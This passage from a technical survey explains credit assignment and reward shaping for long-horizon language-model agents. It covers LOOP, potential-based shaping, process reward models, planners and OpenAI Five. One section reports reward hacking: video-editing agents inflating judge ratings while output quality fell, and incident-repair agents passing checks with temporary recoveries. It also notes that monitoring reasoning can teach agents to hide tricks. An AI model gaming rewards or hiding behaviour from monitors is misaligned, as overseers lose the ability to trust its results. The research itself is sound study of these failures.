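Equal credit for every step can also produce large improvements when attempts are easy to run. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, including email, payment and shopping apps. In one task, the agent must find from text messages how much the user owes two friends for a holiday and then pay them. The agent could take up to 40 turns, and its score was the share of automatic tests that the final result passed.

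The researchers used only 24 training scenarios, with three versions of each. Their method, LOOP, ran every task six times and gave all the tokens the agent wrote in a rollout the same credit. Its main differences from GRPO are that it doesn't divide by the standard deviation and that it uses each batch of rollouts for several updates. Success rose from 39.2 to 71.3 per cent on new tasks, and from 21.0 to 45.7 per cent on a harder set that included unfamiliar apps.

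GRPO scored 58.0 per cent on the first set, and PPO with a learned value function scored 50.8. LOOP's 13-point lead over GRPO is about as large as GiGPO's lead on ALFWorld, although LOOP doesn't try to identify the important steps. Adding back the division by the standard deviation lowered LOOP's score by nine points, so ordinary details of training can matter as much as better credit assignment.

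Most of what the agent learned was useful in nearly every task. It read the apps' documentation about 60 per cent more often, used words such as "assuming" about 30 times less often, and gave up after a failed command about a third as often. Because such habits recur across tasks, even a crude score is enough to identify them after enough rollouts. Training the model to imitate correct solutions to the training tasks instead produced only 6.2 per cent success.

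Chen and colleagues think the variety of the rollouts also helped. In 100 attempts at one task after training, the agent succeeded 98 times and used 94 different sequences of commands. Such variety gives the trainer many alternatives to compare and makes it harder for the agent to memorize one solution.

With six attempts at each of the 72 training tasks, a single pass takes 432 attempts. That is practical with simulated apps, but running a real shop for a year 432 times would not be. AppWorld also has no random events, so a bad score always results from something the agent did.

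### When every attempt ends the same way

GRPO's credit is zero when every rollout in a group succeeds, just as it is when every one fails. Self-Credit multiplies that zero by its weights, and the hindsight methods have either no success to look back from or no failure to compare it with. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of N is uninformative in this way is

pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ

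In a group of eight attempts, the chance that all succeed or all fail is less than 1 per cent when the agent succeeds half the time. All eight fail in 92 per cent of groups when it succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and all eight succeed in the same share of groups when it succeeds 99 per cent of the time.

Rollouts that all receive the same score can still provide some training signal. If they all succeed, the discount factor in GiGPO can still give the quicker ones more credit. If they all fail, a value function trained on other tasks can assign a high value to a promising situation that one of them reached. A score with intermediate values, such as LOOP's share of tests passed, makes ties less common. The trainer can also make success more likely by starting the agent near the end of the task, as Du and colleagues did. Researchers in robot control had used similar restarts since at least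 2017.

The shop's profit has the opposite problem because eight simulated years would almost never end with exactly the same amount. There would almost always be a difference to divide among the steps, even if luck had caused all of it. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, profits that differ by $100 produce credits as large as profits that differ by $100,000. If the agent turned down the lease in all eight years, comparing those years would not show how much it would have earned by signing.

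## Can intermediate rewards be added without teaching the wrong plan?

Intermediate rewards give an agent feedback before a long task ends, but they can also change which plan earns the highest score. One form of intermediate reward provably avoids this, because the rewards it adds cancel out by the end of the task. How much it helps still depends on the quality of the judgement behind it. Most intermediate rewards for language-model agents take other forms, and agents have learned to increase some of these rewards while performing worse on their tasks.

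Long plans are especially vulnerable to badly chosen intermediate rewards because they often give up some reward early to earn more later. Suppose the shop would make $4,000 a month at its old site, or $48,000 over the year. At the new site it would make $1,000 a month through June, while customers find it, and $9,000 a month from July, or $60,000 in all, so the lease is the better choice. Now the developer adds a bonus worth $5,000 for every month with a profit of at least $3,000, so that the agent doesn't have to wait until December for feedback. Staying earns the bonus twelve times and scores 108,000, while moving earns it six times and scores 90,000, so the agent learns to turn down the lease.

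Giving the agent each month's profit as it came in would have been harmless because, without discounting, the twelve payments would still add up to $60,000 or $48,000. The bonus caused the problem by rewarding the agent for looking successful each month.

### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a developer can add the following reward to every step without changing the best policy:

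F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are again the situations before and after the step. Φ, the *potential*, gives each situation a number, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. The agent gains reward when the potential rises and loses reward when it falls.

Suppose an agent can move goods from a storeroom to a shelf, move them back, or sell them from the shelf for a reward of 10, and γ is 0.9. A naive bonus adds 3 every time the agent puts goods on the shelf. The alternative is a potential of 3 for goods on the shelf and 0 for goods in the storeroom or sold. The agent then receives 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for putting goods on the shelf, −3 for moving them back, and 10 − 3 = 7 for selling them.

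| Plan, starting in the storeroom | No added reward | Naive bonus | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the goods out and sell them | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Move them in and out for ever | 0 | 15.8 | 0 |

The agent's best strategy under the naive bonus is never to sell anything. If the bonus is replaced with the potential, each round trip gains 2.7 and then loses 3 one step later. Discounting reduces that loss to 2.7, so the gain and loss cancel.

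Researchers ran into this problem before they had the theorem. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. They report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

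The theorem works because the added rewards telescope. Over a rollout of N steps, their discounted sum is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's choices can't affect Φ(s₀), the potential at the start, so that term lowers every plan's score equally. The potential at the end can change which plan scores highest. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which one action leads to a final state with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another leads to a final state with no reward and a potential of 1,000. At γ = 0.9, the first action scores 109 and the second scores 900. The developer therefore has to set Φ to zero wherever a rollout ends, including when it ends only because the agent has reached a step limit. If Φ counted the shop's stock and were not set to zero on 31 December, the agent would spend the last week filling the storeroom to raise its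 score.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without knowing more about the environment, a developer cannot be sure that any other kind of added reward will leave the best policy unchanged. Rewarding each milestone only once stops the agent from collecting the bonus in a loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that it can still change which run scores best. For example, a single bonus for a profitable first quarter would put the lease at a disadvantage.

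### A safe potential can be useless

The theorem holds for every potential, including a bad one. The ideal potential is the value of each situation under the best policy, which in the example is 9 for the storeroom and 10 for the shelf. With these numbers, putting the goods out and selling them each earn 0, and taking them back earns −1.9 immediately. An agent could then find the best plan by looking only one step ahead. But a developer who knew these values for the shop would already know the best plan, including whether to sign the lease.

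Suppose the developer uses the cash in the bank as the potential instead. Signing the lease requires a $10,000 deposit, so the agent loses 10,000 points in January. Later rewards make up for this by the end of the year, so the lease is still the best choice in theory. In practice, the agent first has to learn that a shop with less cash and a better site is worth more. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard learning methods, adding the potential has the same effect as using it as the agent's first guess at the value of each situation. A bad first guess takes time to correct, and the agent has few chances to correct it because it sees the final result only once a year, in December.

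With GRPO, the safe form may have no effect. GRPO adds up the rewards in each rollout before comparing rollouts. If Φ is zero at the end, the undiscounted total of the added rewards is −Φ(s₀) for every attempt at the same task, and subtracting the group's average removes it. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) finds that the scores for intermediate sentences in written reasoning cancel in a similar way, leaving only a bonus for the final response. The potential can help only if the trainer gives credit step by step. *PGPO* (2026) does this by estimating the potential of a situation from all the rollouts in a group that pass through it, much as GraphHCA estimates chances of success.

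A language model can also supply the potential. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses a model's score between 0 and 1 as the potential, so inaccurate scores can slow learning but don't change the best policy. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), this guarantee holds even if the potential changes during training. The guarantee doesn't cover systems in which a model writes an arbitrary reward function.

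Rewards that avoid teaching the wrong plan aren't guaranteed to speed up learning, either. When *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared the two kinds of reward on a humanoid robot, the potential-based kind sped up learning only slightly. Its advantage was that the results depended much less on how large the developer made the rewards.

### Partial credit from a checklist

The simplest way to judge a language-model agent's work is to have a program check it against a list of requirements. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, used such a list to test how much partial credit helps. Their agents planned trips in TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency with six search tools. Each itinerary had to follow commonsense rules, such as not inventing a flight, and meet the user's constraints, such as a budget or a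 diet. An itinerary succeeded only if it passed every check.

The researchers first trained models released in 2024, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, to imitate 1,198 successful runs by a stronger model, averaging nine tool calls each. They then applied GRPO with four different rewards. The first counted only success. The second also counted passing all the commonsense rules or all the user's constraints. The third added credit for the share of checks passed, and the fourth moved from the third reward to success alone during training. The last column shows average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions that the agents had not trained on.

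| Reward | Trips, 1.5 billion | Trips, 3 billion | Trips, 7 billion | Questions, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| Success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% | 38.7% |
| Credit for each complete group | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% | 42.9% |
| Credit for each check | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% | 36.7% |
| Each check, then success only | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% | 41.1% |

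All four rewards that Wu and colleagues tested did far better than imitation alone. Compared with rewarding only success, giving credit for each check scored 0.7 points lower with the smallest model, 0.4 higher with the next and 1.9 higher with the largest. With 1,000 test trips, chance alone would typically shift such a gap by about two points, before counting differences between training runs. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need the staged reward, that the largest does best with detailed credit, and that rewarding only success is insufficient, but these figures support a weaker conclusion.

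Rewarding only success probably worked because the agents already succeeded sometimes. Even at a 6.9 per cent success rate, about 44 per cent of groups of eight attempts would contain a success if all tasks were equally hard. Partial credit should matter more when successes are rarer, but it doesn't replace easier tasks. When the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter model with the staged reward on hard trips only, it succeeded in 25.9 per cent of test trips, compared with 49.9 per cent after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard ones.

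The largest model lost about five points on the factual questions after training with credit for each check. The paper attributes this drop to overly dense rewards, but the model also lost three points with the sparsest reward, so density can't be the whole explanation.

These checks need little validation against the final result because together they define it. But they all come at the end of a run, as did the partial credit in Surge AI's office training. The study therefore compares detailed final scores with crude ones, and does not show whether rewards during the run would help.

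### A model that estimates the chance of success

A *process reward model* is a trained model that scores each step. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentPRM* that for agents it should estimate progress towards the goal, because a step is rarely just correct or incorrect. An agent that clicks the wrong button can usually go back. Some useful steps also look like setbacks. In their example, an agent has to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment there. A reward model that measured distance from the comment box would penalize leaving the page, even though this step makes the agent more likely to post the comment.

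AgentPRM is in effect a value function. It is trained on the outcomes of 16 runs of each task, so no person has to label the steps. A second term in the training loss penalizes errors in the predicted change in value from one step to the next.

Xi and colleagues tested the judge, AgentPRM, by using it to guide a search. At each turn the agent proposed several actions, and the search kept the ones AgentPRM scored highest. In WebShop, with a 3-billion-parameter agent and the widest search, success reached 76 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for a judge trained only on whether finished runs had succeeded. AgentPRM also scored actions in successful runs higher than those in failed ones, and in two environments it made reinforcement learning more stable than the other judges did.

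In the same tests, a wider search did worse when it relied on a bad judge. With a 0.5-billion-parameter agent and the judge of finished runs, success in WebShop was 19.5 per cent when the search kept two candidates, but 8 per cent when it kept eight, with eight proposals from each. More candidates gave the search more chances to find actions that the judge overrated.

The longest of these tasks allowed only 20 turns, so outcomes were far easier to collect than in the shop. The judge's estimates also reflect the abilities of the agent that produced the training runs. If that agent always mismanaged large shops, the judge would correctly predict that signing the lease leads to a loss, and would discourage a decision that a more capable agent could make profitable.

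### Agents that judge their own steps

*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) removes the separate judge. Before each action, the agent writes a short assessment of its latest step and labels it positive, neutral or negative. The label guides the next action. During part of training, it also adds 0.1, 0 or −0.1 to the run's score, where completing the task is worth 1.

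This reward isn't potential-based, and it could easily dominate the real reward. An agent that labelled all 50 steps of a failed ALFWorld run positive would collect 5 points. The researchers therefore gave the labels no weight for the first 40 training steps, raised it to full value by step 50, and reduced it to zero between steps 70 and 80. The table shows the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model in WebShop.

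| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| GRPO without self-assessment | 32.0% |
| Self-assessment as guidance only | 49.2% |
| Also as reward, from the start | 39.7% |
| Also as reward, introduced late and kept | 53.2% |
| Also as reward, introduced late and removed | 56.3% |

Most of the gain came from writing the assessment before acting. Rewarding the labels from the start lowered performance by almost ten points, while the full schedule raised it by seven.

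To check whether the judge had improved, Wang and colleagues held the acting agent fixed and gave it assessments from different stages of training. The agent's success rate rose from 18 per cent with early assessments to 27 per cent with late ones. The later assessments were more useful as advice, but this test doesn't measure how often a step labelled positive led to success.

Advice can also replace one mistake with another. Among failed WebShop runs by untrained models, the share in which the agent bought a product too early fell from 69 to 22 per cent with self-assessment, but the share in which it kept repeating the same search rose from 18 to 68 per cent.

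### When the score rises and the work gets worse

*Reward hacking* means obtaining reward in an effective but unintended way. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward itself from loopholes in the environment. Intermediate rewards mostly add to the risk of flawed rewards, because they introduce more things to score.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) documents one such case in agents that edit video. A judge model rated every turn and gave higher ratings to behaviour such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on the work. The ratings kept rising, but the quality of the finished videos fell after the thirtieth update. The paper suggests that the agents spent so many of their limited turns on inspection and reflection that they had too few left for editing. On all but one type of task, agents trained with a fixed weight on the judge's ratings did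 worse than agents trained on the outcome alone.

The researchers then lowered that weight to zero between updates 20 and 30. This reduced the problem, and the agents reflected even more often than with a fixed weight. The early ratings had therefore taught the agents a habit of reflecting, which the outcome reward could then keep from becoming excessive.

Another safeguard is to give the intermediate reward only if the final result is right. *OpenReward* (2025) did this for a model that uses search tools to judge long answers. The model searched far too much when searching was rewarded regardless of the result, and too little when searching wasn't rewarded at all. The paper doesn't claim that the condition prevents all gaming of the reward.

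A final check that runs too early may measure only an intermediate state. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), where agents repair faults in computer systems, some agents passed the checks with a temporary recovery instead of a lasting fix. To find such cases, the researchers had GPT-6 Astra rate each run afterwards against a rubric, and compared its ratings with other models' ratings and human reviews. Such ratings can catch a trick that the rubric describes, but rewarding agents based on them could also teach agents to hide the trick. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) warns that monitoring an agent's reasoning gives the agent a new target to game.

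### What the judge has to know

Reducing the intermediate reward's weight to zero and giving that reward only after success both depend on frequent final results. With one profit figure a year, the shop's agent would get few corrections after the weight reached zero. If the agent got a bonus for careful planning only in good years, careless agents would also get it when they were lucky, and careful but unlucky ones would not.

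An intermediate reward is therefore sound only if the judge's scores reflect something true about the long-run result, such as which rents usually end in losses. If the scores only reflect how detailed a business plan is, using them in a potential function would limit the harm but would not make them informative.

The developer can test this by giving the judge 200 old leases with only the information available when the owners signed. If 70 of the 100 it rates highest made a profit, compared with 40 of the other 100, its ratings have some predictive value. If the profitable shares are 55 and 50 per cent, 200 leases are far too few to confirm a difference. A second model's approval is no substitute for this test. Chen and colleagues warn in their survey of long-horizon agents that the signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may share the same assumptions about progress.

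Even after the judge passes the test, the developer has to keep comparing its scores with the profits from leases the agent chose itself, because training changes which leases the agent signs. The agent will favour sites that the judge overrates, and those may be rare among the 200 old leases.

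## Does dividing a task into subgoals shorten the horizon?

Dividing a long task into subgoals shortens the horizon if the agent can check its success at each subgoal before the whole task ends. In experiments with simulated robots, a shorter horizon let learning methods use far more data. Separate planners have also helped language-model agents, though mostly on short tasks, and stronger models gained less. Subgoals don't make the final result arrive any sooner, so they help little with a decision, like the lease, that can only be judged by that result.

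### Twenty subgoals of fifty actions

If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of a ruinous error at each step, it completes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. Suppose the same steps are divided into 20 subgoals of 50 steps each. A *planner* then makes 20 decisions about what to do next, and an *executor* makes 50 decisions to carry out each one. The executor reaches a given subgoal in about 61 per cent of its attempts (0.99^50), so it has plenty of successes and failures to learn from.

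Dividing the task makes it easier only if the agent checks each subgoal and retries it after a failure. The agent then needs about 1.65 attempts per subgoal and finishes the task in about 1,650 actions on average. Without retries, the chance of reaching all 20 subgoals in a row is still 1 in 23,000, and the average is 23 million actions.

Dividing a task into subgoals shortens the horizon only if each subgoal can be checked separately and the agent can undo a failed attempt. A milk order nearly meets both conditions, but the lease meets neither.

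### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh gave this idea a standard mathematical form in 1999. An *option* consists of a start condition (the situations in which the agent may begin), a policy to follow until the option stops, and a stopping condition (the probability of stopping in each situation). Restocking the dairy shelf could be an option that may start whenever there is milk in the storeroom and stops when the shelf is full or the milk runs out. A single action counts as an option that always stops after one step.

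For the planner, an option is one decision, however many actions it takes. If an option lasts k steps and ends in situation s′, the planner moves its estimate of the option's value towards

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)

Ordinary temporal-difference learning is the case where k is 1. If each option lasts 50 decisions, the shop's chain of 7,000 value estimates shrinks to 140, so an error of 0.0001 per estimate adds up to 0.014 instead of 0.7.

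Options don't change how later rewards are discounted, since V(s′) is still multiplied by γᵏ. They can also rule out good plans. If the only option for buying milk orders a full pallet, no sequence of options can order half a pallet. The developer can keep single actions available as well, but then the planner has more choices to learn about.

### A billion steps of data

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more data can make up for a long horizon. It used offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings instead of its own attempts. Simulated robots had to rearrange eight cubes, walk through a large maze, or solve puzzles with 20 or 24 buttons, in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours.

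For each task, a script recorded robots doing random things, such as moving a cube somewhere or pressing buttons in any order. The researchers trained agents on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion recorded steps. To remove other difficulties, they gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and left out goals that the recordings might not cover.

None of the four standard methods could solve all the tasks, even with a billion steps of data. All four scored zero on the cubes at every data size. On the 20-button puzzle, SAC+BC, which learns values while staying close to the recorded behaviour, succeeded 17 per cent of the time with a million steps and 16 per cent with a billion.

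The researchers then shortened the horizon in two ways. The first method based each value update on the rewards from the next 25 or 50 recorded steps, as in the formula for options. The second used one network to choose a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and another to choose the actions to reach it. Their own method, SHARSA, combines the two by proposing 32 subgoals and picking the one with the highest estimated value. The table gives success rates after training on a billion steps, or 100 million for the maze.

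| Method | 20-button puzzle | Eight cubes | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Imitation with subgoals | 5% | 27% | 27% |
| SAC+BC | 16% | 0% | 36% |
| SAC+BC with longer updates | 71% | 0% | 91% |
| SHARSA | 96% | 21% | 53% |

The two versions of SAC+BC provide the clearest evidence about the cause, because they differ mainly in the length of the updates. Changing that length raised success on the puzzle by 55 percentage points but did nothing for the cubes, where subgoals raised imitation's success rate from zero to 27 per cent. A long horizon therefore seems to cause two problems for the agent, estimating the value of distant results and learning which action now leads towards a distant goal.

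A simpler experiment shows how the first problem arises. An agent moved along a chain of 256 to 4,096 positions. At each position, the right action took it forward and the wrong one sent it back to the start. The data covered every position and action, so the agent didn't have to discover anything by luck. As the chain grew, a method that updated its values one step at a time got worse faster than one that used 64 steps. Both methods' estimates agreed about equally well with the later estimates used to train them, but the one-step estimates were much further from the true values, and their errors grew with distance from the goal.

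Park and colleagues tried other remedies, including using networks up to 35 times larger and training five times as long. Some helped on particular tasks, but none worked as well overall as shortening the horizon. The standard methods learned well with two cubes or 16 buttons. Those versions are shorter but also have fewer possible arrangements, so the results don't isolate the effect of length.

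Shortening the horizon had limits too. With only a million steps of data, SHARSA and the longer updates scored zero on the 20-button puzzle, below ordinary SAC+BC. SHARSA's success rate on the cubes fell from 36 per cent with 100 million steps to 21 per cent with a billion. Even with two levels, a very long task still leaves a long horizon, because at least one level must make 1,000 or more decisions in a task of a million steps.

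These results apply only partly to language-model agents. GRPO learns directly from the final score, so it has no chain of value estimates in which errors can build up, though noise is still a problem. OpenAI Five learned to play long matches of the video game Dota 2 without an explicit hierarchy, so subgoals aren't always necessary.

### Learning to plan from finished runs

Subgoals were easy to define for the robots because any position 25 or 50 steps ahead in a recording could serve as one. A language-model agent usually needs subgoals in words. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024 as a planner and another as an executor for tasks on websites. If a user wants to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project, the planner writes two steps: open the list of contributors, then find the top one and follow them. The executor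 turns each step into clicks.

The researchers had no suitable plans to train on, and GPT-4o, a stronger model, had too little information about the websites to write working plans from the task descriptions alone. They therefore had an agent attempt tasks and used a scoring model to pick out the successful attempts. GPT-4o then read the actions in each successful attempt and wrote a plan that those actions would have carried out.

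Each successful run provided about eight examples for the executor but only one for the planner. GPT-4o therefore wrote 15,000 more pairs of tasks and plans, though no agent tried out the plans. It first wrote 10,000 pairs in the style of the existing ones, then 5,000 with tasks similar to those the agent had failed.

The table shows success on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites. Each row from the fourth onward adds something to the row above.

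| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 37.0% |
| Untrained | 14.2% | 23.6% |
| Trained on 1,113 plans | 22.4% | 20.6% |
| Plans from 923 more runs | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| 10,000 more plans | 27.1% | 39.4% |
| 5,000 plans aimed at failures | 29.6% | 43.6% |
| A new plan after every action | 44.2% | 53.9% |
| Written reasoning | Not tested | 57.58% |

The trained executor's success rate fell from 37 per cent without a planner to 24 per cent with an untrained one. Even the best planner that wrote a single plan at the start added less than seven percentage points, or 11 tasks.

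Replanning added another ten points, but this gain doesn't fit the idea of a shorter horizon, because a planner that writes a new plan after every action makes as many decisions as the executor. The new plans also recorded what the agent had found out, such as the contributor's name, so some of the gain may have come from better notes. The last row adds written reasoning to both models, but the study didn't test an executor that reasons in writing without a planner. The whole system worked well, with a final score of 57.58 per cent, but the results don't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the task.

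That score was a record in 2025, 8.5 points above that of an agent trained by reinforcement learning without a separate planner. On the larger WebArena benchmark, the same 70-billion-parameter system scored 45.7 per cent, matching the best earlier agent in the comparison. These results come from 2024 models, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do on websites now.

### Rewarding a plan for the help it gives

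A planner can also learn from whether its plans help. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter planner, EAGLET, which writes one plan before another model, the executor, starts the task. A larger model first wrote example plans from recorded runs. Two executors then attempted each task with and without the plan. One was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, and the other was the same model after GiGPO training on such tasks. The researchers discarded any plan that made either executor do worse.

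They trained the planner to imitate the remaining plans and then improved it with GRPO. Apart from a bonus for using the right format, a plan's reward is the sum over the two executors of

B · 1.2ⁿ⁻ᵐ

where B is 1 if the executor did better with the plan and 0 if it didn't, n is the number of actions it took without the plan, and m is the number it took with the plan. A plan that turns a failure into a success and cuts the run from 12 actions to 9 earns 1.73 from that executor. If the successful run takes 15 actions, the plan earns only 0.58. A plan earns nothing if the executor would have done just as well without it, so the planner gets no credit for the executor's own ability.

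The comparison is noisy because it uses one attempt with the plan and one without. If an executor succeeds half the time with or without the plan, a useless plan will seem to help in a quarter of comparisons.

Si and colleagues tested the planner on ALFWorld, WebShop and the simulated science laboratory. The table gives the average score out of 100, including partial credit in WebShop and the laboratory. The last column divides the gain by the gap between 100 and the executor's score without a plan.

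| Executor | No plan | EAGLET's plan | Share of missing points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 59.4 | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 82.2 | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained with GiGPO | 82.8 | 87.6 | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 88.1 | 23% |

With GPT-4.1 as the executor, ALFWorld success was 75.5 per cent without a planner and 84.0 per cent with EAGLET. EAGLET's success rate fell to 77.0 per cent without the imitation stage and to 79.6 per cent without reinforcement learning. The filter and the special reward mattered less. Success was 81.7 per cent without the filter and 81.5 per cent with a simpler reward based only on how much of the task the executor completed.

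The paper also claims that EAGLET needs an eighth as much training as GiGPO, because its planner took about 50 rounds of reinforcement learning while GiGPO took about 400. But one of the two executors used to judge the plans had been trained with GiGPO. A developer who doesn't already have such an executor would have to train one too.

### Do stronger models need a separate planner?

The gain from EAGLET's planner fell from 19.9 points with the weakest executor to 3.6 with GPT-5, partly because GPT-5 had less room to improve. As a share of the points still available to each executor, the gain fell only from 33 to 23 per cent, so the planner was still useful to a much stronger model.

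EAGLET, an 8-billion-parameter model, may have helped GPT-5 because it knew more about the environments rather than because it planned better. It had trained on tasks from these environments, while GPT-5 had only one worked example. It could therefore give GPT-5 useful advice about, for instance, where household objects tend to be. Some of the tests used new rooms or new versions of the experiments, but none used a new domain. Si and colleagues say that transfer to tasks with a very different structure is still an open question.

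Writing a plan first can help even without a separately trained planner. When GPT-4.1 wrote its own plan for ALFWorld, its success rate rose from 75.5 to 79.5 per cent, nearly half the gain from using EAGLET. Current models usually reason in writing before they act, so they may already get much of this benefit.

Better training of the executor can also make the planner unnecessary. GPT-5 with EAGLET's plans completed about 90 per cent of ALFWorld tasks. Without a separate planner, 7-billion-parameter models trained with GraphHCA or GACA completed 97 to 98 per cent. But GPT-5 took only about ten actions per ALFWorld task, few enough for one model to plan and execute without much difficulty.

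### Summarizing past work

When a long task fills the model's context, the agent can continue from a summary of its history, as the Self-Credit agents did. According to *FoldAct* (2025), early systems compressed the history by fixed rules, later ones learned to summarize it from examples, and more recent ones learn to summarize through the same reinforcement learning that trains them to act.

*CompactionRL* (2026) is a method of this last kind. The agent continues with its summary and an exact copy of its latest steps. Because the summary is part of the rollout, training can make a good summary more probable, just as it does with a good action. In one test, the researchers kept the acting model the same, changed only the model that wrote the summaries, and found that success depended heavily on the quality of the summaries.

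In the Self-Credit experiments, adding summaries while keeping equal credit for every turn raised accuracy by about four percentage points. In *ReSum* (2025), a search agent with summaries did better than one that had to stop when its context was full. This was true at all five context limits tested, especially the tightest. That comparison mainly shows the benefit of being able to continue after the context fills.

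Summarising shortens the text an agent has to read without shortening the horizon. In March, the shop's agent must decide whether to mention in its summary that notice on the lease is due in September. If it leaves this out, the mistake won't show for six months, and the bad result then has to be traced during training to one missing sentence. Repeated summaries add to the risk, because if each monthly summary has a 95 per cent chance of keeping an important fact, the fact has only a 54 per cent chance of surviving 12 of them.

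### Who chooses the subgoals?

Park and colleagues could take subgoals from recordings because they covered almost everything a robot might need to do. Erdogan and colleagues took theirs from successful runs. They acknowledge that without existing training data, their method needs a model that can already complete some of the tasks. If no agent has ever run the shop well for a year, there are no good runs to write plans from.

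Plans written from successful runs can also recommend steps that worked only by luck. If a business had a profitable year because a new café opened across the road, a plan written from that year will include the lease but not the café.

A subgoal can also succeed while making the final result worse. EAGLET's reward for short runs is a mild example. Raising its factor from 1.2 to 2 made GPT-4.1's ALFWorld runs slightly shorter but lowered success by about one percentage point. That drop is only about three tasks, so it is weak evidence that the stronger reward did harm.

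A much worse case for the shop would be if the planner set a subgoal of having $30,000 in the bank by the end of June. The executor could reach it by not reordering stock. The check would pass on 30 June, but the shelves would be empty in July. The developer could add a minimum stock level to the check, but the executor might then save money by skipping repairs or paying suppliers late.

The formula for options does account for this, because it includes V(s′), the value of the situation in which the option ends. A planner with accurate values would value $30,000 and empty shelves less than $20,000 and a full shop, and would choose a different subgoal. But an executor that learns only from the check gets no feedback on what happens in July. The planner has to learn those values from how the year ends, so it still depends on the one result that arrives in December.

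## Can simulated worlds or early indicators stand in for long-run results?

A simulated world can stand in for long-run results if it responds to the agent's actions much as the real world would. Early indicators can stand in if they capture every way a decision affects the final result. A video game meets the first condition exactly, and one large job-training programme came close to meeting the second. More simulated time can't show whether either condition holds for a decision like the lease, so a developer still needs some real long-run results.

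### Forty-five thousand years of one game

A simulator lets a developer run many attempts at once, restart from the same point and, if the simulation needs little compute, run it faster than real time. OpenAI Five is the classic example of a long-horizon agent trained this way. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base, and beat the world champions in April 2019. A game lasts about 45 minutes and requires about 20,000 decisions from the agent, compared with about 80 moves in chess (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). According to OpenAI, the agent played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself in ten months.

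The simulated games ran at half the speed of real ones because the computers could then run more than twice as many in parallel. The machines sent play to the trainer in 34-second fragments, since a complete game could take two hours and waiting for it would have delayed each policy update by that long. In smaller experiments, learning slowed significantly when the data came from a policy only about eight versions old, which meant a lag of minutes in a project that lasted ten months.

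A simulated shop could run much faster than a real one, but the agent still needs time to make each decision. At ten seconds per decision, a year of trading with 7,000 decisions would take about 19 hours. A developer could fit about 450 successive years of trading into one real year, and could run many simulations in parallel.

Learning from fragments of a game requires some feedback before the game ends. OpenAI Five had a value function and a long list of intermediate rewards. Winning gave each character 5 points, dying subtracted 1, and each unit of gold added 0.006, so 1,000 gold was worth more than victory before further adjustments. Berner and colleagues loosely based these rewards on potential-based shaping, but acknowledge that its guarantee of leaving the best strategy unchanged doesn't apply. They could accept this risk because they measured progress by wins and losses, which they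 could observe thousands of times a day. They also trained a small version on wins and losses alone. It learned much more slowly, but it consistently beat a hand-written program.

The developers lengthened the agent's horizon gradually. They expressed the discount factor γ as a period of game time,

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the 0.133 seconds between decisions. Over the project, H rose from 60 to 840 seconds, which changed the weight of distant rewards enormously.

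| Discount horizon | Weight of a reward ten minutes away |
|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.005% |
| 180 seconds | 3.6% |
| 360 seconds | 19% |
| 840 seconds | 49% |

When the researchers trained an agent with a 180-second horizon and then lengthened it, the agent won more often, though the gains diminished. They later trained a second agent from scratch, raising its horizon only from 180 to 360 seconds, and it won over 98 per cent of games against the original. Extending the horizon beyond 360 seconds was therefore unnecessary. Even at 840 seconds, a result 45 minutes away had little direct weight in a decision made in the first minute, so the agent depended on intermediate rewards to connect the two.

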